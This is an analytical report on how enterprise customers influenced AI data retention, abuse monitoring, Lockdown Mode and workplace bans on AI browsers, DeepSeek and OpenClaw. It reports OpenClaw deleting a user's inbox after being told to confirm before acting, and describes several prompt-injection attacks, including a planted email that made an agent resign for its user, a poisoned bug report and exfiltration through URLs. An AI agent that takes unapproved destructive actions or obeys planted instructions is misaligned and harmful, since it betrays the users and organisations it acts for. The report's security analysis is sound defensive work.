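In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could threaten its commercial success, especially if competitors did not follow. But it called storage "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, promised to keep offering ZDR and previewed the company's own way of monitoring across requests. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule.

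Anthropic's replacement was Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets the customer hold the stored data. Anthropic explained in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models that required retention. It designed EFS with more than 100 customers and consulted every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, eight members of an organisation for large financial institutions spent months with Anthropic working out who would hold the data and encryption keys, and when a person could look at the data. One testimonial, evidently from Wells Fargo, described the result as "exactly what we asked for".

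This is much stronger evidence of buyers' influence than Anthropic changing its terms after losing sales. Anthropic gave its customers' objections as the reason, and the product closely matches what they wanted. The work had already taken months when OpenAI made its announcement, so the announcement could not have prompted it, although competition may have made Anthropic more willing to compromise. Fable also had problems besides the retention rule. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) describes how Anthropic abruptly withdrew the model in June, soon after its launch.

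The concession weakened monitoring for a time. Although Anthropic had called storage essential, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under ZDR until EFS was ready. The terms in Anthropic's *Covered Models* limited this mainly to customers' internal applications, kept real-time classifiers on, and let Anthropic withdraw the arrangement after misuse. Those limits would stop many outsiders from using an eligible company's account, but they would not stop a criminal who had stolen an employee's login.

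### Monitoring data that the customer holds

With EFS, the customer can store its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. An automated system scans a rolling window of this data for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. Pogorelec reports that the case contains no prompts or responses, so the team must investigate using its own records.

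OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also works across related requests. The customer can hold the data, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with a key that the customer controls. OpenAI began rolling it out on 22 September 2026, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. When the system detects a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account.

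This gives outsiders some protection even if the customer does nothing. In Anthropic's description of EFS, the flags go to the customer, whose own staff handle them. That should work well when a criminal has stolen a law firm's login, because the firm wants to stop the intruder. It works badly if the customer is itself planning the attack or has nobody to read the alerts. Anthropic's real-time classifiers may catch some of these cases, but they are weakest against attacks made up of harmless-looking steps.

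Customers have to trust the software in both systems. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that even when employees cannot see the data, the developer's software has to decrypt it to scan it. As of August, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that OpenAI's design was feasible but hard to verify, and that ZDR moves the work of investigating an incident to the customer.

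Better technology could reduce the need for trust. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* for combining confidential computing with remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software a machine is running. Tetali lists software updates and appeals among the difficulties. A customer that OpenAI has suspended over an alert may have to reveal its prompts in an appeal to show that it did nothing wrong.

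Anthropic's contract terms leave it unclear whether the company can keep flagged content under EFS. Anthropic says that neither it nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data is in the customer's storage. But its general rule allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years, even under ZDR, and *API and data retention* makes no exception to that rule for EFS.

Another answer is to vet customers before giving them ZDR or access to the most dangerous models. OpenAI and Anthropic already require approval for ZDR, and Anthropic limits Mythos to approved partners. OpenAI also makes ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its rules. Willing, however, wrote that there were almost no systems for checking identity around frontier AI. Vetting can keep out an anonymous attacker who opens a new account, but it does little about an intruder, a dishonest employee or a stranger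 using an app that an approved company has built on the model. It therefore cannot replace monitoring.

Customer-held logs resolve more of the conflict than vetting or real-time checks alone, because they preserve evidence that spans many requests. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers who use their own storage pay their cloud provider for it and need staff to investigate the flags. A large bank already has such staff, but a small clinic may have to accept the developer's standard storage.

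### Which customers get stronger confidentiality

As of August 2026, OpenAI did not offer ZDR on any consumer ChatGPT plan, free or paid, and Anthropic excludes its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans. A person who tells a chatbot about an illness on one of these plans therefore has less confidentiality than a company that shares the same kind of information under a negotiated ZDR agreement. The developer can also monitor that person's conversations over time, which may protect other people.

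Retention and monitoring terms vary among business customers. By default, Google does not log suspicious prompts from customers with a master agreement, but it does log those from customers on its online terms and may have people review them. The 2023 default of not training on customer data covered small API customers automatically, but zero data retention has mostly gone to customers that could negotiate or qualify for it.

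The law adds to the demand for ZDR. In January 2026, OpenAI let customers use its API for health data covered by HIPAA, the American health privacy law, only if they signed a healthcare agreement and had either ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring (OpenAI, 2026). A hospital that asked OpenAI to store less data may therefore have been trying to meet its legal duties rather than seeking an advantage over other customers.

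When Anthropic began training on consumers' conversations in August 2025, it also extended its usual 30-day retention period to up to five years for users who allowed training. The longer period applied to new or resumed conversations on its Free, Pro and Max plans, and the 30-day period remained for users who refused. The change did not apply to its business products or API, where it could have reduced Anthropic's sales. Claude Implementation's *Security Reference* (2026), a guide for companies considering Claude, says the most common question in procurement is about training on prompts.

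In May 2025, a court order revealed another difference between plans. The court was hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, and it ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. OpenAI said the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without ZDR. ChatGPT Enterprise and the university version, ChatGPT Edu, were exempt. ZDR customers were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored conversations of theirs to preserve. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations under the order ended on 26 September 2025.

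The exemption for ChatGPT Enterprise depended on the scope of the order, and another court could have included it. ZDR gave customers firmer protection, because a court cannot make a developer preserve text that it never stored. Small companies on the Team plan or the ordinary API were in the same position as consumers, even though OpenAI did not train on their data by default. Customer-held logs bring back some of this risk, because the text is stored for at least 30 days. As of August 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed whether someone suing them could obtain logs from a customer's servers.

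## Advice to block AI browsers and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Zero data retention limits what a developer keeps, but it does not stop an attacker from tricking the product into sending a customer's data elsewhere. This danger grew in 2025, when developers released web browsers with AI agents built in. In December 2025 Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies on technology, told security chiefs to block all these browsers for now. About ten weeks later OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, a setting that cuts ChatGPT off from much of the internet.

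### Prompt injection in a browser

According to Thurrott's *All AI Browsers Should be Blocked for Foreseeable Future*, Gartner defines an AI browser as one with a sidebar that answers questions about the page the user is viewing and an agent that can move through websites and complete tasks, including on sites that require a login. The best-known examples were Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which came out in October 2025. Thurrott added that Microsoft Edge, which comes free with Windows, also met the definition, and that Google was rushing to add agents to Chrome.

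Prompt injection is more dangerous in an AI browser than in a chatbot with no outside access, which could at worst give a bad answer. The browser's agent has to read emails and web pages to do its job, and it may follow an attacker's instruction as if it came from the user. The agent can do most of what the user can do, and OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) listed forwarding a sensitive email, sending money and deleting files among the possible results of an attack.

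OpenAI also showed an attack working in a test. It planted an email telling the agent to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

Simon Willison (2026) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. Removing any one prevents the theft. An agent in an employee's browser usually has all three. It would be little use for office work without private data, and it could not read the web or the inbox without outside content, so Willison thinks the ability to send data out is by far the easiest to remove.

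Large employers have more to fear from these attacks than individuals do. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one web page in 10,000 contains a malicious instruction and that the agent obeys one such instruction in 1,000. A person whose agent opens 20 pages each working day would suffer a successful attack about once in 2,000 years, but a company with 5,000 such employees would suffer one about every 100 working days. A failure rate that seems negligible to a consumer may therefore be unacceptable to a security chief.

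### Gartner's reasons and conditions

*Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, a note by Gartner analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts, argued that the browsers' default settings put the user's experience ahead of security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* summarised the risks it listed. The browser may send confidential material to the developer's cloud. A malicious page may take control of the agent or trick it into giving up a password. The agent may also make expensive mistakes without any attacker, such as booking the wrong flight, and employees may tell it to complete their compulsory cybersecurity training for them.

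The employer would bear nearly all of these harms. Gartner's advice therefore gave developers a reason to improve confidentiality, product security and reliability, but little reason to work on wider safety.

Gartner said an organisation could make an exception if it examined the AI services behind a browser and found their security acceptable. The organisation should still teach staff that anything on screen might go to the developer, so they should not have highly sensitive data open while using the sidebar. Organisations with little tolerance for risk might have to keep the block for longer, because Gartner expected agents to continue making mistakes.

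Some practitioners doubted that companies could meet these conditions. In TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*, Will Tran of the security company Spin.AI said that developers would not let customers audit a model's inner workings or training data. Akhil Verghese, who runs the AI consultancy Krazimo, added that the terms of service might change after the customer had checked them. A security review has the same weaknesses, but they are more serious with a browser because it can expose every system an employee opens in it.

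Nobody has published a count of the organisations that followed Gartner's advice. The nearest figures concern secure enterprise browsers, which give employers more control over what staff do online. According to a February 2026 Gartner guide quoted by Palo Alto Networks, which sells browser security, clients' enquiries about these products grew by about 100% a year between 2023 and 2025. Most of that growth came before Gartner issued its advice, and clients who enquired did not necessarily block Atlas or Comet.

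A count would also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* told companies to try the browser only with low-risk data. OpenAI left Atlas off for Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled it, so a company could keep it out of its official workspace by doing nothing, though it would still have to stop staff from installing the consumer version. Atlas was on by default for customers on the Business plan, which small companies can buy without going through a salesperson.

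### The case against a blanket ban

Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* called the ban futile. It argued that the danger comes from AI agents and the data they can reach, and that Microsoft 365, Slack, Zoom and Google Workspace already contain such agents. A company that blocks Comet can hardly block Microsoft's products too. Employees can also paste a confidential document into an ordinary chatbot, and those who want to automate a boring task will find another tool.

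This argument shows that a ban leaves many risks in place, but a ban can still remove others. An employee has to choose to paste a document into a chatbot, whereas an AI browser's sidebar may pick up whatever is in the open tabs without the employee noticing, as the security instructor MJ Kaufmann told TechNewsWorld. Blocking the browser removes that risk. Security Boulevard suggested buying specialised AI security tools instead, and named several, but those tools also have to cope with attacks that AI developers have not solved.

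Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, objected more mildly, telling Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans are "rarely sustainable long-term strategies" and recommending that the AI services behind each browser be assessed. Gartner had recommended a similar assessment as a route to approval, so the two disagreed mainly about what to do in the meantime.

*Security Experts Warn Companies to 'Block All AI Browsers Now'*, a PC Mag article reposted by APH Networks, reported that a British government agency, like Gartner, had flagged AI browsers as a potential threat.

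### How Lockdown Mode works

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (13 February 2026) announced Lockdown Mode, a setting for a small group of people who face serious attacks, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI wrote that most users did not need it.

Developers usually defend against prompt injection by training the model to ignore malicious instructions. Lockdown Mode is designed for cases where this training fails. It limits or switches off features that a tricked model could use to send data to an attacker. OpenAI calls these limits "deterministic", meaning that they follow fixed rules rather than depend on the model's judgement. If an attacker tricks the model into trying to visit a website, the software blocks the request and the attacker receives no data.

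When browsing the web in Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only saved copies of pages, so its requests stay inside a network that OpenAI controls. With an ordinary request for a live page, the website's owner can see the address requested, and an attacker could try to make the model put private information into that address. When ChatGPT reads a saved copy, the attacker receives no request. The drawback is that search results may be out of date or missing.

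The table shows what the setting changed as of December 2026, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*.

| Feature | Effect of Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved pages only |
| Agent mode and deep research, which produces long reports from many sources | Off |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
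| Files | ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, but can use files that the user uploads |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Users cannot let it connect to the network |
| Connected apps on personal and small-business accounts | No live access or changes to outside services where these conflict with the protections |
| Connected apps in workspaces run by an administrator | The administrator chooses which apps and actions to allow |
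| Codex, the programming agent | No change to its network access |
| Memory, shared conversations and training on conversations | No change |

In a large organisation, an administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people to it. This role overrides any other role that would give them a blocked feature. On a personal account, the user can switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat.

Connected apps are the largest gap for big organisations, because Lockdown Mode does not turn all of them off automatically. An agent that can post to a shared channel could leak a secret to an attacker who can read it. OpenAI therefore advises administrators to allow only apps they trust, and to avoid actions whose results an outsider might see. It considers reading from a trusted app less risky, although the app may hold the data an attacker wants. The protection Lockdown Mode provides depends partly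 on how carefully the customer configures it.

Lockdown Mode also does not stop malicious instructions from reaching the model, so one in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer. OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leak, and fixed rules can contain mistakes. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had found a way around the setting and that OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

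Willison considered Lockdown Mode promising because it does not rely on a model, which an attacker can deceive, to enforce its limits. He also concluded that if some users need the mode, ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably protect everyone else from a determined attacker.

### Labels for risks that remain

On the same day, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for some features of ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. For example, a programmer who gives Codex access to the internet sees the label beside the setting, with an explanation of what might go wrong and when the access is appropriate. OpenAI said it would remove a label once its protections had reduced the risk enough for general use.

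Alongside the labels, OpenAI acknowledged that some features that use the network carry risks that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". This supports the main premise of Gartner's advice, although OpenAI concluded that users should decide for themselves whether to take the risk.

The labels also have a contractual effect. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the company's standard promises about its services do not cover labelled features. A customer that turns one on may therefore find it harder to hold OpenAI responsible if something goes wrong. In 2023, buyers' worries about copyright led developers to take on risk by offering indemnities, but here OpenAI disclosed the risk and left more of it with the customer. A security chief can still use the label to identify which features to switch off first.

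### Whether the advice led to Lockdown Mode

The dates fit the idea that Gartner's advice prompted Lockdown Mode. OpenAI also released the feature first on plans for organisations, with controls for administrators, so the company clearly had institutional buyers in mind. But its announcement did not mention Gartner, bans or customer requests. Developers often credit customers because it makes them look responsive, as Microsoft did for its copyright promise and Anthropic did for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. This omission is therefore modest evidence against a direct link, although OpenAI may not have wanted to draw attention to an influential adviser telling customers to block its product.

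OpenAI had also been working on the problem for years before Gartner's note. In December 2023, Willison (2023) reported that OpenAI had begun checking images before ChatGPT displayed them, because an attacker could use an image request to send data out. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, described a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode", which helps users monitor the agent on sensitive sites.

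On 22 December, less than three weeks after the note, OpenAI announced a security update for Atlas. The company had trained a model to attack the browser agent, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. The attacker wrote a malicious instruction, tested it in a simulation of the agent, studied the agent's reasoning and tried again. OpenAI then trained the real agent to resist the attacks that had worked. It said that a new class of attacks found in this internal testing had prompted the update, and that it had been building such defences since long before Atlas came out.

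In the same post, OpenAI wrote that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". Lockdown Mode, released less than eight weeks later, is consistent with this. OpenAI still could not guarantee that the model would recognise an attack, but it could guarantee that certain requests would never leave its network.

OpenAI had already applied a similar rule to links, as *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explained on 28 January. Before an agent opens a link automatically, the software checks whether the exact address is in an index of public web pages, which OpenAI builds without using anyone's conversations. An address already on the public web is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. If the address is not in the index, the agent must try another site or the user must approve the link.

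OpenAI would therefore probably have built something like Lockdown Mode without Gartner's note. Ten weeks could be enough time to build a feature that mostly switches other features off, so the note may have affected its timing or presentation. But nothing public shows that it did, so the evidence of buyers' influence is much weaker here than for Anthropic's retention rule.

Lockdown Mode was also an odd answer to Gartner, which had objected to browsers that act for their users, because it turns agent mode off instead of making it safe. Companies that wanted employees to use an agent with confidential data still had no version they could approve with confidence. Lockdown Mode was more useful to companies that wanted ChatGPT without the agent, and they could restrict only their most exposed staff.

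### From institutional plans to personal accounts

OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode on ChatGPT Enterprise and on versions for universities, healthcare organisations and teachers. In February, OpenAI said consumers would get it within months. On 4 June, the company began extending the setting to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small companies on the Business plan. Those small companies had waited nearly 16 weeks longer than large ones, although they were less likely to have security staff who could protect them in other ways.

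Lockdown Mode is available to more users than zero data retention or the no-training default, neither of which OpenAI has extended to consumers. This is probably largely because OpenAI loses little when a few cautious people switch off deep research. Lockdown Mode does not change the training setting, so a free user can have the same protection against data theft as a bank executive while OpenAI continues to train on that user's chats.

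Fewer people also benefit from Lockdown Mode than can use it, because users have to know they are at risk, find the setting and accept a less capable product. The no-training default of 2023, by contrast, protected even small API customers that never looked at their settings. Lockdown Mode does indirectly protect some other people, such as a journalist's sources, whose messages an attacker might otherwise steal from the journalist's account.

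The defences that reached the most people were those users did not have to turn on. OpenAI gave the retrained agent to all Atlas users and, according to its later account of its defences, applied its check on outgoing data to browsing in Atlas and to deep research. The company attributed the retraining to its own research, not to a buyer's demand.

### Other browsers and the advice in late 2026

In October, *10 Browser Security Vendors Making Moves In 2026* (Alspach, 2026) listed Google and Microsoft for new work on AI and agent security. Google, Microsoft and Perplexity are not on record as having changed a browser because of Gartner's note. The list also included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which sell security products to employers. An employer that buys protection from one of these firms can allow an AI browser without waiting for the browser's developer to improve it,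 which reduces the pressure on the developer.

Gartner's advice to block AI browsers became harder to apply as the products changed. In July, OpenAI announced that it would close Atlas on 9 August, less than ten months after launching it. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported that the ChatGPT desktop app would get a built-in browser that could log into accounts and download files, and a second browser on OpenAI's servers where agents could work remotely. OpenAI also planned to put some of the features into a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). Employers that had blocked Atlas but approved ChatGPT now had to decide which parts of the ChatGPT app to allow. Security Boulevard had correctly predicted, at least for OpenAI, that agents would spread into everyday software.

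The reasons for Gartner's advice have held up better than its focus on browsers. Gartner expected understanding the risks to take "years, not months", and in December 2026 OpenAI still described prompt injection as "a challenging research problem". An organisation that cannot tolerate a leak still has good reason to keep agents away from its confidential systems, and some employers have banned OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. Instead of banning agents, others have limited them. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) reported in September that security chiefs were adding guardrails to stop agents with too much access from causing unintended harm.

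## Bans on DeepSeek and OpenClaw, and whether employees obey

An employer can refuse to sign a contract for ChatGPT's business plan, but anyone can download the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot or the agent OpenClaw for free, without a contract or a purchasing department. Employers that banned these tools therefore had no payment to withhold and had to rely on staff to comply.

### DeepSeek's app and the grounds for banning it

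DeepSeek released its R1 model in mid-January 2025, and within weeks its chatbot topped Apple's list of app downloads. The security company Armis said that roughly 70% of its customers had requested blocks on DeepSeek, and Netskope, another security company, said that 52% of its clients were blocking the site entirely (Bloomberg report of 31 January, carried in Claims Journal, 2025). Organisations that pay for such services are probably more cautious than most employers, so these figures likely overstate how common blocks were.

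Most of the objections concerned confidentiality. DeepSeek said in its privacy policy that it stored data in China and trained its models on what people typed and uploaded, including their keystrokes. The policy also allowed it to share data with the authorities at its own discretion. American officials had warned that Chinese law can compel companies to help gather intelligence. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that anyone on the internet could access a DeepSeek database that included some chat history. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported the problem.

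Governments began blocking DeepSeek's chatbot within weeks. Fortune (2025) listed Taiwan's government, NASA and the US Navy among those that had blocked it, while Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered a nationwide block. In Australia, the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Direction Update* (2025) told federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from all their systems and devices. According to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, the department's secretary was concerned about how much data DeepSeek collected and who might order it to hand the data over. Western Australia followed with its own ban and gave its agencies until 19 February to report that they had complied (WA Government, 2025).

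South Korean companies took different approaches to DeepSeek, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Korean IT Companies to AI Main Ministry*. SK Telecom banned it for work. LG Uplus blocked it on the company network and asked staff to avoid it on their personal computers too. Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app and had just signed a partnership with OpenAI, was the first Korean technology company to ban it. The search company Naver told staff not to use any AI service for work if it stored data on outside servers, but did not name DeepSeek.

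Any developer could try to meet the condition in Naver's rule, but if DeepSeek is banned because it is subject to Chinese law, it can do almost nothing to resolve the objection short of leaving China.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that employees could not use the DeepSeek app because data might go to China and the answers might contain Chinese propaganda, as Alper reported for Reuters. Microsoft also kept the app out of its app store.

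Alongside the bans, Claims Journal reported a further concern from security researchers that DeepSeek's services appeared to have weaker safeguards against helping criminals write phishing emails or look for software flaws. None of these employers is on record as giving this wider safety concern as a reason for a ban.

### The same model on other companies' servers

DeepSeek publishes R1's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model without sending DeepSeek any data. Microsoft ran R1 for customers of its Azure cloud service while forbidding its own staff to use DeepSeek's app. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Smith testified that Microsoft's engineers had tested the model for security gaps and propaganda and had "changed the code" to remove harmful effects. That description is too vague to show how much safer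 the Azure version was.

Some governments made the same distinction. The *Administrative Guideline* from the Australian state of Victoria bans DeepSeek's apps and websites but exempts open-source models that an agency runs on a government system with suitable precautions, provided the entire codebase is open to inspection. DeepSeek publishes its weights but not everything it used to train them, so an agency might have to argue that R1 qualifies. Police and regulators can get permission to use the app, but only on a separate device with no access to official information, and they may enter only public information.

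Moving the model to another company's servers deals with some of the objections and leaves others.

| Objection to DeepSeek | Effect of running the model elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Data goes to China | Solved if the new host keeps the data in another country |
| DeepSeek trains on what users type | Solved, although the host's own data terms now matter |
| DeepSeek secures its systems poorly | Solved, although the customer now depends on the host's security |
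| The model obeys instructions planted by attackers | Remains unless the host or customer adds protection |
| The model helps people who ask for something harmful | Remains unless the host filters requests or answers |
| The model repeats Chinese government positions | Remains unless someone retrains the model or filters its answers |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, ran the comparison in September 2025. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered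 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The difference in political content was smaller in absolute terms. About 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers agreed with misleading Chinese government claims, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The weights ran locally, so the bias appeared to be part of the model rather than a filter on DeepSeek's website.

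A White House plan told CAISI to assess Chinese models, and the commerce secretary used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI. That is a reason to read CAISI's summary cautiously, but a political motive would not easily explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%. The results may also be out of date. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covered the newer model's abilities and cost, not whether DeepSeek has made it harder to hijack. V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, so companies still have a reason to look for an acceptable way to use it.

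Rehosting solved the main problem for employers worried about leaks without any concession from DeepSeek, and no employer is on record as having obtained one. Microsoft had its own reason to offer the model, since it sells the computing power that customers use to run it. People outside the contract gained much less from rehosting. A bank's ban on the DeepSeek app has no effect on a criminal who downloads the weights, and NIST pointed out in a 2026 assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, that whoever hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well they resist ordinary users.

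### OpenClaw at Meta, smaller firms and Korean companies

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer and uses whichever language model the user chooses. People send it instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, and it can read their email, manage their files and run programs, sometimes without being asked.

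The best evidence for the bans comes from Kakao, which confirmed that it had restricted OpenClaw on its internal network and work devices "to protect the company's information assets" (Seo, *AI Freely Controls Computers*, 9 February 2026). Naver and Danggeun, which runs a marketplace for second-hand goods, reportedly did the same. Seo described these as the first formal bans on a specific AI tool by Korean companies since DeepSeek. China's industry ministry warned about insecure installations of OpenClaw but did not ban it, according to Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks*.

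Jason Grad, chief executive of the technology company Massive, told staff on 26 January to keep OpenClaw off company hardware and away from work accounts, before any of them had installed it. Grad called the policy "mitigate first, investigate second", according to Attack of the Fanboy. The chief executive of Valere, another technology firm, announced a ban in a LinkedIn video.

The report about Meta is the best known and the least certain. It rests on one executive, who told Wired anonymously that he had warned his team they could lose their jobs for installing OpenClaw on their regular work laptops (Villpress' *Meta and Other Tech Firms Restrict OpenClaw Use Amid Mounting Security Fears*). His account covers only his own team, so it does not establish that Meta had a company-wide ban.

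The employers had good reason to worry. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that some users had left OpenClaw's control page open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of such pages with a quick search. An intruder could read months of private messages and collect every password and access key the agent used. O'Reilly also showed how easily an attacker could spread harmful code through ClawHub, a public library of add-ons called "skills". OpenClaw is also exposed to prompt injection because it reads outside messages and web pages.

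OpenClaw could also cause damage without an attacker. Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer said that giving an agent like OpenClaw more access makes it both more useful and more dangerous. Its developers can fix individual flaws, but they cannot easily remove the risk created by its main attraction, the ability to act on its own. Shea-Blymyer thought it fortunate that hobbyists were trying it first, because companies could learn from their accidents.

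OpenClaw can end up on a work computer even when employees obey a ban. Krebs on Security described an attack in which a criminal planted an instruction in a public bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's AI system read the report and followed the instruction. The attacker then used further flaws to slip a malicious package into an official update, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of machines. The owners had not chosen to install it, so a warning to staff would not have prevented this.

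### Who responds when nobody is selling

Steinberger's project had no sales team to hear complaints and no contracts to lose, but it still changed a great deal in 2026, partly because so many people were looking for flaws. In a post on OpenClaw's blog, he recalled the project receiving fifteen security reports a day. The project fixed errors in how OpenClaw checked identities and asked for approval. It also blocked ways of escaping OpenClaw's sandbox, which limits what a program can access.

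Some of these fixes took features away from ordinary users. Steinberger wrote that the project had tightened its rules even where the looser ones had been fine for someone running OpenClaw on a single home computer. Buyers of ChatGPT Enterprise got extra controls without free users losing anything, but organisations and hobbyists shared the same OpenClaw program.

By June, the chipmaker NVIDIA was helping to scan every skill on ClawHub for hidden instructions, and each skill came with a card describing what it did and where it came from. According to OpenClaw, businesses that ran the agent in production were also helping to secure it. These businesses could repair the program themselves, which customers of a closed product cannot do, though they had no supplier to pressure.

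OpenClaw 2.0 followed at the end of August, adding stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions, and logs of the agent's actions. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, judged that it could increasingly isolate agents as well as its critics wanted, but did not necessarily do so by default. A company with a security team can find and set the right options, but someone who installs it at home may not.

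The clearest response to the bans came on 29 September, when Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, announced a version of OpenClaw for organisations. Lin wrote that most IT departments banned agents like OpenClaw by default. Organisations had told the project that they needed stronger common standards for security and governance before they could adopt agents fully, and Lin presented the new version as an attempt to meet that need. It puts hard barriers between trusted and untrusted work, and lets a company run everything on its own servers and choose its own model. At launch it was suitable only for internal trials, and a finished version was planned for later in the year.

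The project named the bans as part of its reason for the enterprise version, which is better evidence of influence than OpenAI gave for Lockdown Mode. However, Lin had no figures for how many organisations had banned OpenClaw, and the announcement was also a form of advertising, even though the product is free. Monitor's *OpenClaw z novo poslovno različico rešuje ugled izvirnega izdelka* (2026) also linked the enterprise version to company bans, but it appeared four days later and may have repeated the announcement's claim. The bans explain the administrators' controls better than the earlier repairs, which the project would probably have had to make anyway because of researchers' reports.

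OpenClaw Enterprise began at OpenAI, which donated it to the foundation that now runs the project. Red Hat and NVIDIA helped develop it. None of the three companies charges for it, but all can profit if companies run more agents, because OpenAI sells access to models, NVIDIA sells the chips that run them, and Red Hat sells support for open-source software. They can therefore lose potential sales when a company bans the free product, which gives them a reason to make it acceptable. A free tool without such backers would have to rely on volunteers.

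Kakao restricted OpenClaw at work but also had a commercial interest in the agent. It let outside users connect OpenClaw to PlayMCP, a platform that gives AI tools access to services such as Kakao's calendar and maps. According to DigitalToday, Kakao added a login code that expires after ten minutes and a way to disconnect the agent immediately. Allowing these connections was compatible with the workplace ban, because the ban protected Kakao's own data and the connections exposed only the data of users who agreed to them.

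### Where the 71% figure comes from

Shadow AI is employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved. On 7 September 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, warned that shadow AI could expose company data and was likely to persist. The NCSC cited research in which 71% of UK employees had used unapproved AI tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

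The figure comes from Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*. The polling company Censuswide surveyed 2,003 UK employees in October 2025, including at least 500 from large businesses and 500 from the public sector. The data were 11 months old when the NCSC used them.

Microsoft did not publish the exact question, but the 71% counts employees who had ever used an unapproved consumer AI tool at work, not employees who disobeyed a ban. It could include someone who used ChatGPT once at a company with no AI policy. When asked why they used such tools, 28% said their company offered no approved alternative, and some of those companies may never have banned any tools.

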